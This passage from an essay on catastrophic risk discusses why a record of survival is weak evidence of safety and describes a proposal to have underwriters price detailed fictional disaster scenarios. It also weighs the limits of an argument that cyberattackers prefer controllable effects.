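As with the nuclear false alarms, a record of survival is limited evidence of safety. Even if the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack were 5% each year, there would be about a one in five chance of going 30 years without one (0.95^30). *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of judging future risks only by past experience the "Lucretius problem". It proposes that one group write detailed accounts of disasters that have never happened and that insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely and costly each would be. A US terrorism insurance programme already does something similar, and has asked insurers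 how much they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect the method to reduce exaggerated fears as well, because detail makes implausible steps easier to spot.

Maschmeyer's argument about control applies best to governments that want a limited effect on a particular enemy. It is less reassuring about attackers who don't care where the damage stops, such as someone releasing a pathogen. It also doesn't apply to a president ordering a nuclear strike, who controls the weapons without having to hack anything. The sceptics' case is stronger for power grids and software than for pathogens and nuclear weapons, because repairs can't undo deaths.
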